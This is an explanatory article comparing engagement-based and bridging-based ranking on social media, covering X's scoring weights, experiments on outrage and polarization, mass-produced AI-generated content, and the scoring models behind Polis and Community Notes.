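# Bridging-based ranking as an alternative to engagement ranking for manufactured outrage and AI-generated content

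## Two ways to rank posts: by engagement and by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking puts first the posts, comments or other online items that people on opposing sides both approve of. Large social media platforms usually use engagement-based ranking instead, which orders posts by the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time they will probably get. Critics argue that engagement-based ranking favours posts that make people angry, a concern that has grown more pressing now that AI can produce such posts in bulk. Some researchers and platforms have turned to agreement across groups as a correction. Whether the correction works depends on what a platform ranks and where its information about approval comes from, and systems called "bridging" differ on both.

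### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it has released much of the code behind its main "For You" feed. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished feed to the sources of its posts. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble things the user has responded to before. It discards duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The software combines those estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and inserts advertisements and account recommendations between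 them.

The score is a weighted sum. If *p* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* the weight the platform has given that action, then

score = *w*(reply) × *p*(reply) + *w*(repost) × *p*(repost) + *w*(like) × *p*(like) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the weights from the code that Twitter released in March 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, the model predicts that a user will reply to one post with probability 0.02, repost it with probability 0.01 and like it with probability 0.10, so the post scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33. A second post has probabilities of 0.002, 0.03 and 0.30, and scores about 0.21. The first post ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the second. X has since cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the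 same, the scores become 0.16 and 0.19, and the order flips. The example was chosen to be close enough for this to happen. Across Li and Gao's collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, X's new weights barely changed the order (a rank correlation of 0.995).

The weights reflect the company's judgment of what each reaction is worth and are not determined by the data. Platforms revise them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. They are also not always public. The 2025 code listed 30 weights as zero and stored the working values elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X published a set of weights again in August 2026.

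Some weights are negative. The notes accompanying X's current code list blocking, muting and reporting among the predicted actions that push a post down (X, 2026). But the list has only one entry for replies, so a furious reply adds as much to a post's score as a grateful one.

Other companies use different models and weights, but *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes linear objectives of this kind as standard industry practice. Engagement can also be measured in different ways. In 2012, YouTube changed its main business measure from video views to watch time, which encouraged people to make longer videos.

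### Where the idea of bridging came from

Aviv Ovadya, a technologist then at Harvard's Belfer Center, used the YouTube case to make a larger point in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), the report that set out the idea under that name. Ovadya argued that ranking systems distribute attention, which people can turn into money and power, so these systems help determine what sort of politician, journalist or entertainer succeeds. If quarrels hold attention best, ranking by engagement rewards people for starting them. Ovadya proposed a ranking algorithm that instead "rewards behavior that bridges divides".

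Ovadya compared bridging-based ranking with two popular remedies. A reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest post first, does not rank by predicted engagement, but it rewards whoever posts most. Letting users pick their own algorithms gives them more control, but in his view it does little to change the incentives of the people who post. His case assumes that the choice of ranking system has a real effect on how divided a society is, a premise he acknowledged was disputed.

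Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, later explained the method more plainly in Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023). One way is to rank content higher when it gets positive feedback from people who normally disagree, which gives writers a reason to consider how the other side will receive a post. They proposed favouring constructive forms of conflict, not eliminating conflict. Bridging also does not mean filling people's feeds with their opponents' posts, which can make polarization worse, according to research that Ovadya cites.

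The goal concerns how people feel about one another, which researchers usually track through affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large field experiment on alternative feeds, reports that the average gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. The gap can narrow because people warm to their opponents or because they cool towards their own party, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean more goodwill.

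Platforms can't survey users about how every post changes their feelings toward opposing groups, so working systems rank by something easier to observe. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, note that the usual substitute is diverse approval, meaning approval of an item by people who would normally disagree. They trace its first use to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012, ten years before Ovadya's report. Polis, an online consultation tool best known from its use in Taiwan, came later. Its participants vote on one another's statements, and the software identifies statements with support in otherwise opposed clusters of voters. Facebook tried something similar on comments. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 describe comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences as "much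 less likely" to draw reports for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

The best-known case began at Twitter at the start of 2021. Twitter's *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation* announced a US pilot in which volunteers wrote short notes on tweets they believed misleading and rated each other's notes. The notes first appeared only on a separate website. During 2022 the company began to show them on some tweets to a small, random group of Americans, as Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* reported, and in early October it opened the feature to the US public. By then the company called its selection method a "bridging algorithm". Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* explained that a note appears on a tweet only if people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings find it helpful. In November 2022, soon after Elon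 Musk bought the company, Poynter (2022) reported that he planned to keep the tool and rename it Community Notes, the name it still has.

### The same three posts in two orders

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose a platform shows three posts about a town's school budget to 200 people, 100 from each of two groups that usually vote against each other. For each post, the platform counts how many people react in any way, such as with a like, reply, share or angry emoji, and asks everyone whether they approve of the post.

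| Post | Reactions (A + B) | Approvals in Group A | Approvals in Group B | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Group B wants your children to fail" | 82 + 71 = 153 | 61 | 4 | 4% |
| Group A's candidate sets out a budget plan | 58 + 24 = 82 | 90 | 30 | 30% |
| What each school would lose, with replies from both sides | 25 + 22 = 47 | 55 | 52 | 52% |

Ranked by total reactions, the attack comes first, the candidate's plan second and the school-by-school account last. Ranking the posts by the lower of the two groups' approval rates reverses that order. The attack gets so many reactions partly because 71 members of Group B respond to it, only 4 of whom approve.

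Ranking by total approvals would instead put the candidate's plan first, with 120 approvals against 107 for the school-by-school account, because of its strong support in Group A. Under the lower-rate rule, the plan's score would stay at 30% even if everyone in Group A approved of it. It would rise only if more members of Group B approved.

Konya and colleagues call this rule max-min agreement. They used it, together with a second measure, in dialogues among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. The organizers expected unequal numbers from each side, and comparing each group's agreement rate stops the larger side from outvoting the smaller.

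Unlike a live platform, the example has labelled groups and a rating from every person on every post. To make up for missing labels, Community Notes uses a statistical model to infer the groups from past ratings. Missing ratings are a harder problem for a feed, where most people scroll past most posts without reacting.

### Measured approval, predicted approval and the tone of a text

One option is to rank only where people vote. Community Notes and Polis use this approach, called measured diverse approval. Its strength is that members of opposed groups have actually given their opinion, but a new item has no score until enough people from both sides have rated it. It does not require software that understands the item. Ovadya counted this as an advantage because people in many of the regions where he thought ranking did the most harm speak languages that platforms' software handles badly.

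Another answer is to estimate the approval. In one arm of the experiment by Stray and colleagues, a large language model predicted whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging", and software replaced political posts in people's feeds with posts that passed. This method, predicted diverse approval, works on posts that nobody has seen yet, but the approval is estimated rather than observed, and the estimate is no better than the model's representation of the two parties.

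Agreement scores can combine actual and predicted votes. No participant in the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues could vote on every statement, so Konya and colleagues inferred the missing votes before computing agreement. At the end, they put the resulting statements to a real vote.

Other systems called bridging-based score the text of a post instead of measuring approval. Two further arms of the same feed experiment used the Perspective API, a text-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, to rate posts for "bridging attributes" such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One arm moved posts up the feed according to the average of those ratings, and the other also subtracted ratings for insult, moral outrage and similar traits. The classifier scores how a post is written, regardless of who would agree with it. A gentle, well-reasoned essay in favour of abortion rights might score high on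 all the attributes and still get almost no approval from opponents, while a curt post about a broken traffic light could please everyone and score close to zero.

Stray and colleagues use "bridging" both for the attribute scores and for posts that a model expects both parties to like, so a result for one kind of system cannot be assumed to hold for another. Evidence that a tone classifier changed people's feelings is only weak evidence that votes from opposed groups would do the same, and vice versa.

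### Ranking a post and ranking a note about it

Bridging systems also differ in what they rank. A reranked feed scores the post itself, and a post with little cross-group approval moves down, where fewer people see it. Community Notes scores a note attached to the post, and raters' judgments of whether the note is helpful determine whether it appears. Twitter said at the start of the Birdwatch pilot that notes would not affect its recommendations. A post could therefore carry a note that both sides had endorsed and still keep its place in the feed on predicted engagement alone. Thorburn and Ovadya made the same distinction in 2023, when they wrote that Facebook and X had used the core logic of bridging, but not in the main feed.

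A note can still affect a post's reach, because readers who see it may decide not to like or share the post. This is slower and less certain than moving the post down, since someone has to write the note, enough people on both sides have to rate it helpful, and readers have to act on it. But a note can be easier to agree on than the post itself, because raters need to agree only on the correction. People who disagree about a politician, for example, may still agree that a photograph of her dates from another year.

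### Outrage, synthetic content and fabrication

The material these systems might hold back falls into three overlapping categories. Manufactured outrage is content made to provoke anger, for profit or political effect, with or without AI. A page funded by advertising creates manufactured outrage if it posts a real clip of a councillor's clumsy joke with a caption written to enrage people, even if it doesn't use AI.

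Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI generates, whether or not it deceives anyone. For example, an AI-generated drawing of a plant cell in a biology lesson is synthetic, but it doesn't anger or mislead anyone.

Fabricated content presents an event, person or statement that never existed, whether a person or an AI made it. A kindly proverb that someone made up and credited to Einstein is fabricated, although a person wrote it and it angers nobody. An AI-generated video of officials burning ballots at a count that never took place, posted to stir up one party's voters, is fabricated content, AI-generated content and manufactured outrage.

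Neither a reaction count nor an approval rate directly measures these properties. Perspective's moral outrage rating comes closest, but it measures a post's language, so it could miss an infuriating clip with a calm caption. The truth of a claim is even harder to score. Li and Gao judged tweets by the reputation of the websites they linked to, because no verdict on a new tweet's claims exists yet when a platform recommends it. Platforms can add separate detectors, and X's 2025 code has a place for labels that its language model, Grok, attaches to posts. Bekavac and Mayer found "slop" and "low quality" among those labels, but no definition of either in the release.

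## What engagement ranking does for outrage and for AI-generated posts

X's ranking model does not predict whether a post will anger its readers. If engagement-based ranking favours angry posts, it does so indirectly, because anger changes what people reply to, share or linger over. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but it describes its results as correlational. Popular posts might be hostile simply because many people choose to follow hostile accounts. To measure the ranking's effect, researchers have to hold fixed whom people follow.

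### The same users, two timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users, whom they recruited through a crowd-work site in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's personalized ranking would have shown each participant, while covering the screen so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side and how it left them feeling about both sides.

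Milli and colleagues found that authors expressed more anger in tweets from the personalized timeline than in those from the chronological one. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations (SD) across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political tweets, where the SD is based on how much tweets in the chronological timeline ordinarily differ from one another. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.75 SD would make the average political tweet in the personalized timeline angrier than about three-quarters of those in the chronological one. Partisanship and hostility towards the opposing side were each 0.24 SD higher in the personalized timeline. After reading the personalized tweets, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD).

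This is causal evidence about which tweets the ranking selects, because each user's two timelines came from the same moment, so differences in who the users were or whom they followed cannot explain the gap. But the comparison covers Twitter's whole ranking system, including the tweets it added from accounts users didn't follow, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one weight. It also measures immediate reactions to single tweets, not lasting attitudes. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

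Users slightly preferred Twitter's personalized selection to the chronological one overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one (by 0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues therefore built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

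A Republican using such a feed would see fewer insults aimed at Republicans and about as many aimed at Democrats. Asking individuals what they want therefore does not replace a cross-group score, which would also count Democrats' disapproval against an insult to Democrats. The test had only twenty tweets per person to draw on, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of posts to choose from might do better. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if more were available.

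### Whether hostility keeps people on a platform

Engagement ranking rewards hostility only if hostility raises engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After a two-week baseline, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without notifying them. Text counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least about three in ten human judges would call it rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what the treated group saw by 73% relative to the control group.

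People in the treated group used the platforms less. An index combining time, posts viewed, reactions and clicks on advertisements fell by 0.054 SD, a small effect. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

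Random assignment makes this good evidence that toxicity causes engagement and spreads from what people read to what they write. Removing any 7% of a feed might reduce use, but a second experiment, with 4,120 people recruited online, helps address this concern because it varied which posts people saw. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. People did not necessarily enjoy the posts that held their attention. They rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they would want more money to read further hateful posts.

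The experiment did not test ranking, because the extension hid posts after the platforms had chosen them and the platforms' algorithms did not respond to the hiding. Toxicity is also not the same as manufactured outrage, which need not contain rude language. But the finding identifies a motive for platforms to show toxic posts, which the Twitter audit does not. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), a theoretical paper, shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if the content keeps them there longer. In the model, a platform funded by subscriptions loses that incentive because harmful content lowers what users will pay, except when people stay mainly because others do.

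### Seven weeks with X's feed on or off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which looked for effects on people's politics. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers, working without X's cooperation, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

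People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, by 0.14 SD, and their political views moved to the right. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. Each shift was about 0.1 SD. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views.

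Neither switch changed affective polarization. The estimates were precise and close to zero, and they match an earlier experiment that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. This is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that engagement-based ranking makes people hate their opponents. It doesn't contradict the Twitter audit, because Milli and colleagues asked how people felt just after reading each tweet, and such feelings may fade. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling is too rigid to change much in a few weeks, although they note that researchers have deliberately shifted it by reranking feeds. Neither study could detect whether writers learn over the years that hostility attracts engagement, which would make every feed more hostile, including the chronological feed used for comparison.

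Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average about five times as many likes and comments as posts in the other feed. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. The study classified posts by political leaning and type of account but not by anger, so its data cannot confirm that the algorithm promotes outrage.

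A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible explanation for the mismatch between what people say they want and what they get. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

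Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the ranking system to show people more posts that clash with their values. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies were less selective, and Democrats' replies went on average to posts that clashed with theirs. The 2023 code weighted replies far above likes, so a user who argued with a post could be shown more like it and argue again. This part of the study found only an association, based on 961 reactions from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested. X later cut the reply weight, which should have weakened any such loop.

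### When a post costs almost nothing to make

All these studies took the supply of posts as given, but AI changes it. *Measured from the feed* by Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimates the output of text-to-video services in 2026 at 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos. More than half of the lower figure comes from a single tool, Grok Imagine. A video uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, including model training and idle machine time. At an assumed price of ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs one cent. Hardware and the provider's margin add to this, but the total is far below the cost of a person filming and editing a clip.

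Cheap production changes which posts are worth making. Suppose that a post has a probability *q* of going viral, that a viral post earns its maker *R*, and that each post costs *c* to make. The average profit per post is

*q* × *R* − *c*.

If *q* is one in a thousand and *R* is $200, both invented values, the expected income is 20 cents a post. Someone who spends $20 worth of time on each post loses almost all of it, while someone who generates posts for 5 cents each gains an average of 15 cents on each. A thousand generated posts cost $50, bring in $200 on average, and have a 63% chance of including at least one hit. The maker doesn't need to predict which posts will spread, because they can see which ones did after posting them.

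The technology outlet 404 Media calls this a brute-force attack on the algorithm, like trying every combination on a lock. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram by the non-profit AI Forensics, describes accounts that posted the same idea again and again with small changes, such as Donald Trump as a toddler in different settings. Other accounts tried many formats. Posting variants tests both the audience and the ranking, and the maker can copy whatever does well, which raises *q* for the next batch. Software agents can already research trends, write and illustrate posts, and schedule them.

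Stanusch and colleagues call these "agentic AI accounts" and attribute to them 121 of the 140 different AI videos they found on TikTok. They applied the label to accounts whose ten most recent posts were all AI-generated. This criterion identifies accounts devoted to AI material, but it can't show how much of the work software does.

Income from AI-generated posts is harder to document. Platforms pay some creators according to views, and Stanusch and colleagues argue that this can make mass production profitable. They rely on view counts and press reports rather than payment records. The reports include 404 Media's investigation of spammers who profit from AI posts about disasters and misery. In May 2025, four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers used AI-generated material in every video, though some of those channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth. That July,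 YouTube changed its rules to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content".

Paying creators by views also discourages them from disclosing that a post is AI-generated. The literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) cites some experiments in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI-generated, so a creator who leaves the label off may earn more.

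Anger is not a term in this arithmetic. A maker who tests a thousand variants will end up with whatever the ranking and the audience reward. If replies carry a high weight and people reply to posts that infuriate them, testing will lead the maker to infuriating posts. The same process will lead to kitten videos if people watch those to the end.

### What researchers have counted

Measurements of AI-generated material on real platforms differ so much in what they count that their percentages do not form a trend. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*) ran automatic detectors on 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*) took 82,076 posts that had received a Helpful Community Note between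 January 2023 and January 2025 and used a language model to identify which notes said the post was AI-generated. Stanusch and colleagues had people look at the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland.

| Researchers | Period | What they counted | Share AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | July–Sept 2024 | Images in X posts about the US election | 12.3% |
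| Chen and colleagues | July–Sept 2024 | Text of X posts about the US election | 1.4% |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Jan 2023–Jan 2025 | X posts that a Helpful note called misleading | 7.3% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | Top TikTok search results for 13 hashtags | about 25% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | Top Instagram search results for 13 hashtags | 2–5% |

The figure for text is the least reliable. The detector did well on a test set in which half the tweets were AI-written, but humans wrote nearly all the tweets in the real data. If it wrongly flagged one human-written tweet in a hundred, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 1%. The image figure is more reliable, because 12% is too high for a few false alarms to explain. However, Chen and colleagues tested their image detector on AI art and ordinary web pictures, not election memes. The two Instagram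 figures come from the same study, whose text and table disagree.

The share of AI-generated results on TikTok depends heavily on the subject. In Poland, more than half the results for #pope in the second round of searches were AI-generated, weeks after a new pope took office. In Spain, none were, partly because *papa* also means "dad" and the search returned videos about fatherhood. These figures come from searches, whereas a personal feed would show more AI material to people who watch it and less to people who don't.

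Drolsbach and colleagues found that the AI-generated misleading posts received 40% more impressions, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Some of that gap arose because the AI posts more often carried pictures or video and came from different kinds of accounts. After the researchers controlled for subject, tone, media type, account size and month of posting, the differences shrank to 12% for impressions, 16% for reposts and 19% for likes.

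These results are associations. The collection includes only posts with a note that raters on both sides found helpful, which probably favours posts that many people saw. The comparison could be off in either direction if note writers catch AI images earlier or later in their spread than other falsehoods. Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users sent AI videos to other people about 1.15 times as often as other videos, but they did not show why either.

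In a 2026 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for posts on risky subjects and had experts examine 500 of them for deepfakes. They used the EU's legal definition, which covers generated or manipulated media that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Only 33% of the deepfakes carried a label from the platform, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. Because the researchers chose posts by keyword, the results indicate how well platforms label deepfakes and how far some of them spread, but not how common they are. The researchers also cite Chrysidis and colleagues, who found that 11% of the notes on X posts over five years referred to AI generation.

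The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap for criminal and abusive fakes, such as non-consensual sexual images. These have become much easier to make, but systematic data on how common they are remains limited.

### Entertainment, a few busy accounts and people's own choices

Much AI-generated content is not meant to anger anyone. In the TikTok and Instagram searches for Trump and Zelensky, most of the AI material was satire showing politicians as toddlers or in absurd situations. In the Community Notes collection, the AI posts were more often entertainment than the other misleading posts were (19% against 10%) and less often negative in tone (61% against 72%). A language model rated 77% of the AI posts as hard to believe.

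These comparisons are relative, and politics was still the largest subject among the AI posts, at 39%. Three in five of them had a negative tone. Satire can also be manufactured outrage, if it is meant to make one party's voters furious at the other. Stanusch and colleagues found an important exception, an AI clip of a nuclear-like explosion that its maker had labelled as synthetic on YouTube. Someone reposted it on TikTok without the label, as real footage from Iran.

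Most people may see very little false content, but the evidence here concerns who shares such content, not who sees it. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of the accounts spreading images shared 80% of the AI-generated ones, and that 3% of the accounts spreading text shared 80% of the AI-written posts. The accounts that spread the most were more likely to lean right, pay for X Premium and behave like bots. Earlier research they cite found that 0.1% of Twitter users shared nearly 80% of the fake news during the 2016 US election. Users who don't follow such accounts and aren't recommended their posts may rarely see this material. But engagement-based ranking exists partly to carry posts beyond an account's followers, so posts from a few accounts may still reach many users.

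People's own choices also account for part of the problem. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links rather than the site's recommendations. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large-scale experiment, reports that people shared fewer toxic posts after an intervention, mostly because they viewed fewer posts overall and less because they became less likely to share the toxic ones they saw. That pattern is consistent with users' tastes barely changing.

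Ranking influences whom people choose to follow, so its effects are hard to separate from users' own choices over time. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts then made up a larger share of their chronological feeds too, by 9 percentage points. That may be why turning the algorithm off had so little effect. A platform that switched from engagement scores to a bridging score would still draw many of its candidate posts from accounts that people had found through the old ranking.

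## How a cross-group agreement score is calculated

A bridging system based on votes has to turn the votes on each post, note or comment into one score. Its designers must decide how to sort voters into groups and how to combine the groups' results, and both decisions affect which items rank highest.

### The lowest rate and the product of rates

The simplest rule is max-min agreement, the lowest-rate rule from the school-budget example, which works for any number of groups. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that approves of statement *s*, then

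score(*s*) = the smallest value of *a*(*s*, *G*) across all groups *G*.

Someone has to define the groups beforehand. Remesh, the online platform Konya and colleagues used for the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, groups people by what they report about themselves. The rule becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. When participants were also divided by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridged the main divide could fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup would dislike it. Konya and colleagues therefore also scored every statement with the Community Notes model and kept those that did well on either measure.

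Polis finds its groups in the votes instead. As Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain, the software fills in missing votes, places participants on a two-dimensional map where people who voted alike sit close together, and divides the map into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a note by the non-profit behind Polis, gives the score. For each cluster, the software computes

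(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting as certainty. A comment with no votes in a cluster gets one half there, and a comment with two agree votes out of two gets three-quarters, not 100%.

The rule multiplies the clusters' approval rates, so one cluster that mostly disapproves of a comment can give it a low score, however small that cluster is. With three clusters and many votes, approval of 95%, 95% and 5% gives a product of about 0.05, while 75% in all three gives 0.42. Each added cluster also lowers the product, so scores from conversations with different numbers of clusters are not comparable.

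Max-min and the product of the groups' approval rates can rank items differently. Blair and colleagues give the example of 100 voters, split into groups of 70 and 30, and a comment that 60 of them approve. Max-min is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, 60%. The product is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is 43% of the large group and all of the small one. The product is then 0.43, compared with 0.36 when the rates are equal. This is because the product equals the share of cross-group pairs in which both people approve. Of the 2,100 pairs, both people approve in 900 (30 × 30) when 30 from each group approve, and in 756 (42 × 18) when the rates are equal.

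Blair and colleagues' main objection to both rules is that each divides the voters in only one way, so it cannot detect a comment that bridges some other divide. People in a town might split by party on most comments about the school budget but by whether they have children on a few. Blair and colleagues propose dividing the voters by each of the other comments in turn, into those who approved it and those who did not. The software scores the candidate comment across each pair of groups, then averages the scores. They prove that a score must take this form if voters count equally, duplicating the whole electorate changes nothing, and scores from separate sets of comments combine by averaging. In their tests on Polis data, the new scores changed less than Polis's own when votes were missing.

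### The model behind Community Notes

Community Notes doesn't sort raters into named groups. It places each of them on a line, using matrix factorization, a method that explains a table of ratings by a few numbers fitted for each rater and each item. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, made the method famous. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, set out the version used for notes. The software codes a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as

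predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

Every prediction starts from the global mean. The rater intercept measures leniency, so someone who marks almost everything helpful has a positive one. The two factors place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement. If the factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating; if the signs differ, it predicts a worse one. The note intercept measures how much people liked the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoint would explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. Community Notes estimates the factor product so that it can exclude it from this score, whereas a film service would use the product to predict which customers will like which films.

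The software works out the factors from ratings, without being told who is on the left or right. It starts them at small random values and adjusts them until raters who judged the same notes alike have similar factors. Positive and negative values have no fixed meaning, but the resulting scale is political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, fitted the model to 133 million ratings. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. In all 13 countries they examined, the scale matched the main divide between people based on which politicians they follow.

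X fits all these numbers together every hour. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) estimates that this involves about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, or some 9 million numbers. The software looks for the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for every number that isn't zero. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor, so an intercept is penalized five times as much as a factor of the same size.

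To earn Helpful status from this core model, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass checks such as a minimum surplus of helpful over not-helpful ratings.

### Why one-sided support goes into the factor

Suppose that only people on one side have rated a note, and all of them found it helpful. The note may be good, which means a high intercept, or it may flatter their side, which means a factor that matches theirs. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, but the model penalizes intercepts more heavily than factors, so it attributes most of the support to the factor. The intercept accounts for only a small share until people on the other side also rate the note helpful, which the factor can't explain.

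X's designers penalized the intercept heavily because they put avoiding bad published notes ahead of catching every good one. *Community Notes by X*, an essay on the algorithm, quotes the original paper on Birdwatch, which attributes this priority to the "risks to our community and reputation".

A simplified example shows the sizes involved. Let the global mean be 0.5, let every rater have an intercept of zero, and put the raters on one side at +1 and those on the other at −1. If everyone at +1 marks a note helpful and everyone at −1 marks it not helpful, the model has to match two equations:

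0.5 + intercept + factor = 1
0.5 + intercept − factor = 0

The solution is an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5. The model attributes the whole disagreement to viewpoint.

If the raters at −1 never see the note, only the first equation remains, and the intercept and factor must add up to 0.5. The penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which makes the intercept 0.5 ÷ 6, or 0.083, and the factor 0.417. More approvals from the same side do not change this split, so even a thousand leave the intercept at about 0.08, far below 0.40. If the penalties were equal, the intercept would be 0.25.

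If both sides approve of a note, viewpoint doesn't explain the ratings, so the factor stays at zero and the intercept tends towards 0.5. The table also includes a note that one side likes and the other finds "somewhat helpful". The column for 36 ratings accounts for the number of ratings, because having few ratings pulls a note's score towards zero.

| Pattern of ratings | Intercept with 36 ratings | Intercept with very many ratings | Factor with very many ratings |
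|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides say helpful | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One side helpful, the other somewhat helpful | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One side helpful, the other has not rated | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
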